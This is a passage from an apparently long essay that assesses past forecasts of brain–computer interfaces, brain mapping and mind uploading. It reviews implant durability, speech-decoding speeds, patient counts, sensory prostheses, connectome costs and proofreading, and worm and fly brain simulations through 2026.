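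Electrodes also move relative to the brain, which shifts slightly with each heartbeat and breath while a wire fixed to the skull stays still. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, put its first implant into a paralysed man, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. That May, the company disclosed that some of the implant's flexible threads had pulled out of his brain within weeks of the surgery. Its engineers made up for the lost electrodes by changing the software that interpreted the remaining signals.

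The hardware often breaks. Insulation cracks, metal tips corrode and connectors come loose. Barrese and colleagues examined 78 arrays implanted in monkeys, 62 of which had failed (*Failure mode analysis of silicon-based intracortical microelectrode arrays in non-human primates*, 2013). More than half of the failures came within a year. Mechanical faults, mostly at the connector, caused 48 per cent of the failures, and visible biological reactions caused 24 per cent.

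T15's implant has lasted better than those figures suggest. Card and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each plate could still detect spikes after 19 months. The pattern of activity drifted slowly, and the software kept adjusting the decoder in the background to follow it. Paradromics (2026), a Texas company, reports more than four years of stable recordings from electrodes like those in its implant, but in only two sheep. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the human evidence and found that patient groups were small, some patients appeared in more than one study, and long-term follow-up was patchy. Nobody can yet promise that an implant will last for decades, as a person who wanted one for enhancement would presumably expect.

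### From a cursor to conversation

In March 1998 the neurologist Philip Kennedy and the neurosurgeon Roy Bakay implanted an electrode in Johnny Ray, a man in Georgia. The electrode was a tiny glass cone containing wires and substances that encourage nerve growth. Nerve fibres grew into the cone and held it in place. *Direct control of a computer from the human central nervous system* (Kennedy and colleagues, 2000) reported that Ray could move a cursor to letters on a screen. He managed about three letters a minute.

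In June 2004 a research group called BrainGate implanted a plate of 96 electrodes in Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down after a stabbing. *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia* (Hochberg et al., 2006) describes how Nagle opened simulated emails, operated a television, and opened and closed an artificial hand by imagining himself moving.

BrainGate moved on to robotic arms. In *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm* (2012), Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke almost 15 years earlier had used one to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. She succeeded in four of six attempts. Her electrodes still produced usable signals more than five years after they were implanted.

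Typing with a cursor was still slow. To make it faster, Willett and others at BrainGate asked a man with a paralysed hand to imagine writing letters with a pen. Each letter requires a different sequence of movements, and a decoder can tell these sequences apart more easily than straight lines towards keys. In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021), they reported 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words.

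Speech is faster than handwriting, and by then other researchers had begun to decode it. According to *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, a 36-year-old man who had had a stroke reached 15.2 words a minute with 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain. About a quarter of the words were wrong, even though the vocabulary was limited to 50 words.

Two groups published much faster systems in August 2023. The woman in the study by Willett and colleagues attempted to speak at 62 words a minute. Another woman, who was unable to speak or move her limbs, reached 78 words a minute using a system with a grid of electrodes on her brain's surface, which also animated a face on a screen. The August 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives the second system's word error rate as 25 per cent.

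The system that T15 began using in 2023 made fewer errors. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the 2024 preprint about his first months with it, reports that it decoded 97.3 per cent of words correctly within 16 hours of use. Later upgrades also made it faster.

| Published | Method | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cursor moved to letters | Under 1 | Any spelling | Not given |
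| 2021 | Imagined handwriting | 18 | Any spelling | About 6% of characters |
| 2021 | Attempted speech, surface electrodes | 15.2 | 50 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, penetrating electrodes | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, surface electrodes | 78 | 1,024 | 25% |
| 2026 | T15, tests with sound | 30.6 | 125,000 | Under 1% |
| 2026 | T15, silent tests | 49.7 | 125,000 | 3.5% |

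The biggest change came when T15 no longer needed a researcher there to set up the equipment. For the first nine months he did, and he averaged 3.7 hours of use on the days he used it. Regulators then allowed his carers to connect it, and his average rose to 9.5 hours. Over nearly two years he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, kept a full-time job, and talked with his family. He could communicate at 6.3 words a minute with a mouse controlled by head movements, and at 6.8 through an experienced interpreter.

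In everyday use, T15 rated 53 per cent of his sentences as decoded exactly right and corrected another 13 per cent himself. Most of the rest were close enough to follow. The implant connects through his skin to a cart of computers that cannot leave the house, and setup takes about 20 minutes. When Card and colleagues had him choose among large squares on a screen, he conveyed 2.59 bits per second with an ordinary eye tracker and 1.67 with the implant, though the implant was much better for small squares.

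Some people have used simpler implants for longer. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one at home for about seven years without a major technical failure. It detected a kind of mental click, which let the user select items from a menu, but this was far slower than decoding attempted speech.

The newest systems turn brain signals directly into speech, without producing text first. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Davis did this for a man with ALS, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A former singer, also with ALS, sang a scale. This restores the tone and timing that text on a screen lacks, but the equipment is still experimental, and outside experts want to see it fully implanted.

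### How many people have one

For *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), Dohle, Swanson and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2024 and asked research groups about unpublished cases. They found 80 people worldwide who had received an implant that decoded intended movement or speech, 57 of them in published studies. Spinal cord injury was the most common condition, followed by ALS and stroke. Only 18 per cent of the 112 studies measured a clinical outcome, such as how well a patient could grip. Most measured the accuracy of the decoder or success at a set task.

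Companies have since added to the total. Neuralink reported 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also gave it permission to run a pivotal trial, the large study a company runs before it asks to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* points out that this permission is not approval of the implant. Neuralink's participants use it mainly to control a computer. Vance's *The Merge* profiles one of them, Arbaugh, who moves a cursor by thought.

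Synchron makes the Stentrode, a device that surgeons thread through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people have received the first version, one of them more than five years ago. On 12 November 2026 the company paused enrollment in its trial of the second version because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics, according to *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Synchron had found no danger to patients, and the FDA had not asked for the pause.

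Paradromics began its first human trial in 2026, testing a wireless speech implant that records from single neurons. In October the FDA let the company recruit across the United States instead of only within a four-hour drive of a trial hospital.

China became the first country to approve an implant of this kind for sale when its regulator cleared NEO, made by Neuracle with Tsinghua University, on 13 March 2026. Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls it the first invasive brain-computer interface that any regulator has allowed into clinical use. Surgeons at a Shanghai hospital implanted it in the first commercial patient in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

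NEO is much simpler than the speech implants. Its eight electrodes rest on the membrane outside the brain, so they cannot pick up individual spikes. When a person with a neck injury thinks of grasping, a motorised glove closes the hand. 康 (2026) reports in *中國腦機介面率先商用獲准 領先馬斯克 Neuralink*, a Taiwanese news report, that all 32 patients in the trial, across 11 hospitals, could control a grasp. A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, has a flexible implant that sits under the membrane. Qi (2026) reported in July, in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, that the implant had entered the regulator's accelerated review.

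Dohle and colleagues found 80 people, and adding Neuralink's 30 participants and NEO's 32 trial patients brings the total to 142. That total counts some people twice and omits patients at other companies and universities, so the true number by December 2026 is probably between 100 and 250. Liu (2026) notes in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that most of China's BCI companies are still in research, trials or early medical use, despite 9.37 billion yuan of investment since 2013.

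None of the trials described here enrolled healthy volunteers. The clearest case of a brain implant in a healthy person is Kennedy. By 2014 he could no longer get permission to use his electrode in new American patients, and he wanted recordings from someone who could speak normally, so he paid a surgeon in Belize to operate on him. Adam Piore reported in *To Study the Brain, a Doctor Puts Himself Under the Knife* (2015) that Kennedy temporarily lost his speech after the operation. He recovered and recorded his own brain activity for several weeks, but the wound did not fully close and surgeons had to remove the electronics.

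Kevin Warwick, an engineer at the University of Reading, had taken a smaller risk in 2002, when surgeons put 100 electrodes into a nerve in his arm for about three months. Both men were experimenting on themselves, and neither gained an ability that made his implant worth keeping.

### Devices that write signals in

The most successful implants send signals to the brain. A cochlear implant has a microphone and a processor that splits sound into frequency bands. Each band drives one of up to about 22 electrodes in the inner ear, which stimulate the auditory nerve. The inner ear is laid out by pitch, from high to low, so engineers know roughly where each electrode should go. According to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, more than a million cochlear implants had been implanted worldwide by 2022.

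Deep brain stimulation involves even less information. Surgeons place an electrode in a region that helps control movement, and a battery-powered device under the skin of the chest sends it regular pulses. These disrupt abnormal activity without transmitting information. The FDA approved the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. *Deep brain stimulation: current challenges and future directions* (Lozano et al., 2019) estimated that more than 160,000 people had received it.

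Implants have also begun to restore a sense of touch. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (2021), Flesher and colleagues worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When sensors in the robotic hand also triggered stimulation of the touch area of his brain, his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

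Implants to restore vision have been less successful. The Argus II, which European regulators approved in 2011 and the FDA in 2013, sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes of light that helped them find a doorway or a large object. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, found that more than 350 people had received the implant and that some could no longer get repairs when it failed.

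Second Sight had dropped the Argus II to work on Orion, which stimulates the visual cortex directly and so might help people whose eyes or optic nerves are damaged. Six people received it. An earlier venture of this kind ended similarly. In 2002 William Dobelle, an American researcher, implanted electrodes on the visual cortex of blind patients in Portugal, and they lost technical support after he died in 2004.

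A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, has done better. It is a light-sensitive chip two millimetres wide that replaces dead cells in the centre of the retina. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz et al., 2025) reports a trial in 38 people with a common form of age-related blindness. Of the 32 who could be tested a year later, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart with the device, though their sight remained far below normal.

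The closest thing to the memory implants forecast in the 1990s is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there to locate their seizures. The patients looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out from others. A program learned how firing in one part of the hippocampus predicted firing in the next part when a patient remembered correctly. The researchers then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern as the patient saw new pictures. Short-term memory improved by about 37 per cent and memory after a longer delay by about 35 per cent.

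A follow-up study had less impressive results. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features and categories*, Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen 14 patients' memory for particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. Performance changed in 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and in about a third of those it got worse. The patients in both studies had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and the electrodes stayed in only as long as the doctors needed them. Nobody has shown that the method helps people with normal memory, or that it can store a fact a person has not seen.

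### Bits per second

Vinge described brain links by their information rate, so a fair comparison requires converting words per minute into bits per second, which depends on how much information a word carries. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated that a letter carries about one bit when the reader knows the preceding text, or five to six bits for an average word and the space after it. If the reader knows only how common each word is, the figure is closer to 12 bits. The calculation below assumes a somewhat generous 10 bits per word.

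When T15 mouthed sentences silently in tests, he averaged 49.7 words a minute, of which 96.5 per cent were correct. That is about 48 correct words a minute, or 8 bits per second at 10 bits a word. Counting only correct words is a rough way to allow for errors, but a more careful method would not change the result much.

The assumption about bits per word matters more. At 5.5 bits per word, the rate drops to 4.4 bits per second. If all 125,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry 17 bits, and the rate would still be only about 14 bits per second. Vinge's link for stroke patients, at 100 bits per second, is about 12 times as fast as the main estimate, and the optic nerve link, at a million bits per second, is 125,000 times as fast. At 10 bits per word, 100 bits per second equals 600 words a minute, nearly four times the speed of ordinary conversation.

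Results for cursor control are similar. T15 reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of small squares, and Neuralink reported in May 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second.

An implant records far more data than its user communicates. T15's electrodes take 7.7 million voltage measurements every second, which amount to far more than a million bits, but nearly all of that is noise, repetition or activity unrelated to the words. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an implant with a data rate above Vinge's million bits per second, even though its user communicates at fewer than 20.

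### Grades for the implant forecasts

| Forecast | Due date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A brain link of 100 bits per second for stroke patients (Vinge) | None given | Weakly true |
| An optic nerve link of about 1 million bits per second (Vinge) | None given | Cannot decide |
| A memory chip holds 10 million megabytes (British Telecom) | 2025 or 2026 | Weakly true |
| An implanted chip records every thought and sensation (Winter) | 2026 | False |
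| Retinal and neural implants exist but are in limited use (Kurzweil) | 2019 | True |
| Most people have neural implants (Kurzweil) | 2029 or 2030 | Not yet due |
| Information enters the brain along direct neural pathways (cover of Kurzweil's book) | About 2030 | Not yet due |

Vinge's main claim about stroke patients was that a direct link would be feasible and useful to them even if it carried little information. He set no deadline, so the claim can be judged only on whether it came true. Stroke patients have since used implants to type, move a robotic arm and speak, but at rates well short of 100 bits per second, so the forecast is weakly true. Vinge was also right that surgeons would not have to pick out exact neurons, though in the speech implants the decoder does much of the adapting that he expected the patient's brain to do.

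Engineers still lack the knowledge and the electrodes that Vinge thought the optic nerve link would need, and the Argus II, with 60 electrodes, fell far short of a million bits per second. The forecast cannot be called false, because it had no date and such a link may still be built.

British Telecom's forecast of a 10-terabyte chip came close. In July 2025 the Japanese company Kioxia announced a memory package that stacks 32 pieces of silicon to hold 8 terabytes. The forecast was about a component small enough to implant, so it is reasonable to count the whole package, which is not much bigger than a postage stamp. Strictly, though, a chip is a single piece of silicon, and each of Kioxia's holds only a quarter of a terabyte. The forecast counts as "weakly true", which is a good result for one made 29 years ahead.

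Winter's other forecast, that an implant would record a person's experience, is false. With less than a month of 2026 left, no implant records what a person sees, let alone thinks and feels. Perhaps the nearest thing is the log of nearly two million words that T15's system kept, but these were words he was trying to say to other people, and he could switch on a privacy mode when he did not want the system to record.

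In his chapter on 2019, Kurzweil predicted that retinal and neural implants for blind people would exist but have limitations and few users. This accurately described the Argus II and Orion. Researchers were already testing retinal implants in the 1990s, so their arrival was fairly easy to predict. Kurzweil deserves credit for predicting their limited use, which was harder to foresee, when an enthusiast could easily have promised more.

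His forecast for the end of the 2020s is far more ambitious, and three or four years remain. Cochlear implants, deep brain stimulators and the newer devices total roughly 1.2 million. Even if each belonged to a different person in the United States, about one American in 300 would have one. Nearly all of them treat a disability or disease, so they would not count towards the forecast anyway. The wording on the book's cover is much easier to satisfy, since cochlear implants were already sending information to the brain along a nerve before the book was printed, although the wording was presumably meant to include people who can hear.

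## Mapping and copying brains, 1986 to 2026

T15's speech implant has fewer than 30,000 neurons within range of its electrodes, but Merkle and Kurzweil wanted a record of every neuron in the brain. No device can get one from a living person. Researchers have instead mapped the brains of dead animals, starting with a worm in 1986. As of 2026, the largest complete map covers the 166,700 neurons of a fruit fly, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

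### How researchers make a connectome

After fixing the tissue, technicians stain it with heavy metals, such as osmium, that stick to cell membranes. The metal scatters electrons, so an electron microscope shows the edge of every cell as a dark line. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), researchers cut the brain and nerve cord of one female fruit fly into 7,010 sections, each 45 nanometres thick, and collected them on tape. They photographed each section at four nanometres per pixel, fine enough to show the packets that hold a neuron's chemical signals, which are about 40 nanometres across.

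Thin slices can fold, tear or go missing, so some laboratories photograph the top of a solid block, shave it off and photograph the surface underneath. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes this method.

The tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins pieces of different neurons, which can assign a cell thousands of its neighbour's connections. Proofreaders look for oddities, such as a branch that ends abruptly or a cell with two nuclei, then check them against the photographs. For the female fly, 155 proofreaders worked over about three and a half years, for a total of 38.6 person-years.

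Other programs mark the synapses. In the female fly they found 78 per cent of the synapses in a test sample, and 87 per cent of the ones they marked were real. The researchers could identify the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses that the programs detected. Most of the failures were on the receiving side, where a synapse often sits on a fine branch that the software has not attached to any neuron. A map can therefore include nearly every neuron and still lack most of the individual connections.

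### The worm, the gap and the fly

The first connectome mapped was that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge tried to trace its neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the computer was inadequate, so the team followed each neuron through printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years and found about 5,000 chemical synapses. It combined sections from five worms, including a larva and a male, so the diagram does not exactly match any one animal's wiring. The project cost about $5 million in 2025 prices, or about $16,500 per neuron.

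The first complete map of an insect's brain appeared in 2023, 37 years after the worm's. It was of a fruit fly larva and included 548,000 synapses. The only other animals with complete maps by then were the larvae of a sea squirt and a marine worm, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. Biologists had also mapped the original worm again, and Jain and Lichtman note that by 2021 one group could complete eight worms in two years, about forty times the original pace.

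A map of the adult fly's brain, which has nearly fifty times as many neurons as the larva's, followed in October 2024. MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* explains that microscopists had already sliced one female's brain into several thousand sections 40 nanometres thick. The images filled more than 100 terabytes. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that software traced the neurons but made so many errors that researchers from more than 76 laboratories, helped by volunteers, spent about 33 person-years correcting them. FlyWire, the project's website, lists 139,255 proofread neurons, so at 2,000 working hours a year the corrections took an average of about 28 minutes per neuron.

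Maps of two more adult flies followed in 2026, the female described above and a male published in September. Both include the nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord. The male took 44 person-years, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The female took about 30 minutes of labour per neuron and the male 32, no better than in 2024. The three projects overlapped, so this doesn't rule out faster methods, but none of the savings expected from newer software had yet appeared in a finished fly map.

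| Published | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses detected | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | About 5,000 | 15 years |
| 2023 | Fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Not given |
| 2024 | Adult female fly, brain | 139,255 | About 50 million | 33 person-years |
| 2024 | Human cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | About 150 million | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million | A small share proofread |
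| 2026 | Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | About 156,000 | Not given | 38.6 person-years |
| 2026 | Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | About 125 million | 44 person-years |

The synapse counts are not strictly comparable, because each project set its own rules for what to count. The two cubic-millimetre samples from mammals also differ in kind from the fly maps. Each contains an enormous number of synapses, but both were cut from much larger brains, and most of their long fibres run past the edge of the sample to cells that nobody has photographed.

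### Mammals and fish

The human sample came from the temporal cortex of a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Researchers at Harvard and Google released the data in 2021 and published their analysis in 2024. The images fill 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Some pairs of neurons had far stronger connections than expected, and some axons formed knots. People had fully proofread only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

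Before killing the mouse, the researchers showed it videos and recorded the activity of neurons in its visual cortex, as The New York Times (2025) reported. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into 28,000 slices. The recordings, which the human sample lacks, let a modeller check whether a cell's connections explain its activity, but only in the small part of the map that people have corrected.

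A larval zebrafish may become the first vertebrate with a complete brain map. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a six-day-old fish with about 140,000 neurons, whose brain activity researchers recorded before slicing the brain. They describe the work as unfinished and expect proofreading to take about 35 person-years. They have begun sharing drafts with other laboratories, on condition that those laboratories submit no papers based on them before December 2027.

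Current mouse projects are still mapping only parts of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be ready to scan a whole one by 2033. Google Research is helping to map a small part of the mouse brain as the "next best thing" to a human one. Janelia, a leading centre for this work, is phasing out rodent research. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reports that it will concentrate on *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish whose living brain researchers can observe under a microscope.

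### From one cubic millimetre to 1.2 million

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At 1.4 petabytes of images per cubic millimetre, imaging a whole brain would produce about 1.7 zettabytes. In 1989 Merkle estimated that the raw images would take up 1.25 zettabytes, which is close to that total.

Merkle's estimate for the microscopes was less accurate. In 2023 the research funder Wellcome published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain, which *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) summarises. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, to map a brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would need 240,000 microscope-years at the same speed. Merkle had allowed 3,000, with a thousand microscopes running for three years. Finishing in that time would take 80,000 microscopes,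 which would cost $40 billion at his price of $500,000 each.

Merkle's budget had no entry for proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes. Wellcome estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, far more than the $200 million to $300 million for imaging it. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so this comes to just under three hours and $100 to $300 per neuron.

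Even that estimate may be too low. Schons writes that proofreading one mouse neuron, with its long and tangled branches, can take 40 hours or more, and puts the cost for rodents at about $1,000 a neuron. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. The difference probably depends on how thoroughly the proofreaders work, since fixing the worst merges takes a few hours and tracing every small branch takes days.

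At Wellcome's cost per neuron, proofreading alone would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, while Merkle's target for the whole job was less than $1 billion. The proofreading estimate is more likely too low than too high, because human neurons are larger than those of mice.

The cost of mapping each neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on flies and zebrafish, halving roughly every five years over about 38 years. Mapping a human brain for around $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron, another 10,000-fold drop that would take nearly 70 years at the historical pace. Merkle projected that computing would become at least a hundred times cheaper per decade. He based his date on computing, the part of the job whose cost was falling fastest, but most of the expense turned out to be human labor.

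### Whether machine tracing has overtaken those estimates

The early tracing programs saved people little work. Around 2015 researchers began to use deep learning, training a many-layered network on examples traced by hand. The network learns to recognise membranes in all their variations, including the blurred and damaged ones that hand-written rules could not handle. Without this change, mapping the adult fly brain would not have been feasible. But larger brains required more correction of the software's errors, and by 2023 this proofreading accounted for most of the cost. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit laboratory developing a rival method, puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the cost of a mouse connectome. Its own breakdown gives 86 to 95 per cent, which is still most of the cost.

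In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons and proofreads the results. Its developers trained a network on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it has learned how whole neurons branch, how sharply they bend and how thick each part should be. When the tracing software proposes to join two fragments, the network scores the result and rejects joins that would make an implausible cell. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

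Dividing Wellcome's $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading by 80 gives about $90 million to $260 million, close to the cost of imaging. Using a different method, Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that the latest programs have reduced the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

Two other methods could make the imaging cheaper. Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies and adds water, which swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its original width. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate things less than about 200 nanometres apart, but after twentyfold swelling that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres in the original tissue. Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, and they can show coloured labels for particular proteins. E11 Bio gives each neuron a random combination of proteins, which the labels make visible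 as a sort of barcode. If the software loses a fibre and finds it again further on, the matching colours show that the two pieces belong to the same neuron.

Schons thinks that, with all three methods, a whole mouse map could take about five years and $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the first would cost "in the low hundreds of millions". A first human map would cost about $100 billion. Both mouse figures are far below Wellcome's. For proofreading, the newer estimate is probably better, because software has improved so much since 2023. But nobody has used these methods on a whole mammal's brain. An 80-fold saving on a well-prepared sample could be smaller across 500 cubic millimetres of tissue, where staining is uneven, slices get damaged and a rare merge error has many more chances to occur. Wellcome's figures are out of date, but no finished project has yet produced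 figures to replace them.

### What the wiring leaves out

A perfect human connectome would still lack most of the values needed to simulate the brain, such as the strength of each synapse. Electron micrographs give a few clues, because large synapses are usually stronger than small ones. But Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron has at least hundreds of adjustable values.

Jain and Lichtman point out that substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how an entire circuit behaves without leaving any visible trace in its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

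Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing values, but researchers have never recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and most last minutes or hours. The largest mouse recording covers about a million neurons, just over one per cent of the total, measured about 20 times a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17 trillion readings a second, over 800,000 times as many as in the mouse recording.

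Living tissue limits how far this can improve. Researchers can study a dead brain under a microscope for years, but light does not reach far into a living one, and electrodes damage the cells they pass. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose collecting data on wiring, chemistry and activity from the same individual worms, flies and fish to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour. Modellers could then apply what they learn to larger brains that they can map but not record. The plan is sensible, but no one knows whether rules learned from fish will hold for people.

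### Running the worm and the fly

The worm is the natural test of whether a map leads to a working copy, because its wiring diagram has existed since 1986. Volunteers started OpenWorm in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, from the ion channels in its cell membranes to its muscles. Their virtual worm can crawl. But the modellers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to use data from other species for the rest. The simulated nervous system also sent commands to the body but received nothing back, so the virtual worm could not sense its own movements. Unlike real worms, it does not follow smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

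BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, closed the loop between sensation and movement. It takes in simulated sensations and moves in a zigzag path, as a real worm does. Another 2024 project trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict about the next 20 seconds of neural activity, but they had no body or senses. They are simulations rather than emulations because they copy the activity without the mechanism behind it.

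Sceptics of uploading often point to these forty years without a working simulation of a worm. Schons replies that the worm is harder to record than its size suggests. As it crawls, its head swings by almost twice its own width every second, its body twists into loops, and tracking software loses the cells, so recordings from freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. This explains the delay quite well, but it does little to support the forecasts, because a human brain is far harder to record than a worm's.

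Simulating the fly brain has gone better. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the adult fly brain from its wiring diagram. Each of the roughly 140,000 simulated neurons adds up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses and by whether they excite or inhibit, and fires if the total is high enough. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They also used the model to identify neurons involved in grooming. The model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

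The result is impressive for a model with such simple neurons, and it suggests that the wiring carries much of the information for short reflexes. But the test was narrow, and the model did not fly, court, sing or learn. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding response so that it wouldn't interfere.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected this brain model to a physics simulation of a fly's body and released a video of the virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. The brain model produced a few simple commands, such as to walk or turn, and separate software calculated the leg movements. The demonstration shows that activity in a mapped brain can select among ready-made movements. It is still unknown whether the fly's own wiring could produce those movements. This virtual fly could not learn either.

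### Promises at human scale

The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain began in 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland. In 2009 Markram told a TED audience that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 the project had published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The modellers had no connectome for it, so they inferred the wiring from cell shapes and statistical rules.

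In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for funding that was to reach about €1 billion over ten years. The project's headline goal was to simulate a human brain. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its narrow aims and its management, and the project replaced its leadership. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, new kinds of brain-inspired computer and a shared research platform, but no simulated brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

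In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They used about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models, and took roughly ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, at most a fifth of the real number. They guessed at the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show single cells, so the network had almost none of a brain's specific wiring.

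The Fudan experiment shows that computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Schons estimates that about 20,000 current GPUs could run a human brain made of very simple neurons, though they would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies data as the problem, saying that better models depend on "more and higher-quality experimental data". Few people are collecting that data, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

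### Grades for the scanning and uploading forecasts

| Forecast | Due date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic analysis of a 100-micron cube of brain tissue (Merkle) | About 1999 | False |
| A full map of a human brain is possible for under $1 billion (Merkle) | 1999 to 2009 | False |
| A complete analysis of the human brain's connections (Merkle) | About 2019 | False |
| A surgeon moves a living person's mind into a computer (Moravec) | None given | Cannot decide |
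| Significant progress in working out the brain's methods from scans (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Cannot decide |
| Equipment can scan an entire human brain (Kurzweil) | 2020 to 2025 | Weakly false |
| A computer recreates one person's scanned brain (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Tiny robots can scan a brain from inside (Kurzweil) | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Uploading is routine (Kurzweil) | 2040 | Not yet due |

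In 2018, about 19 years behind Merkle's schedule, researchers at Google and in Germany tested a new tracing program on a block of songbird brain measuring 96 by 98 by 114 microns, almost exactly the size of the small cube he had proposed. The program followed nerve fibres for about a millimetre on average before making an error. Merkle had also argued that anyone who could map the cube could map the whole brain, given the money. As of 2026, the largest mapped pieces of mammal brain are about a thousand times the volume of that cube, and people have corrected only a small part of those maps.

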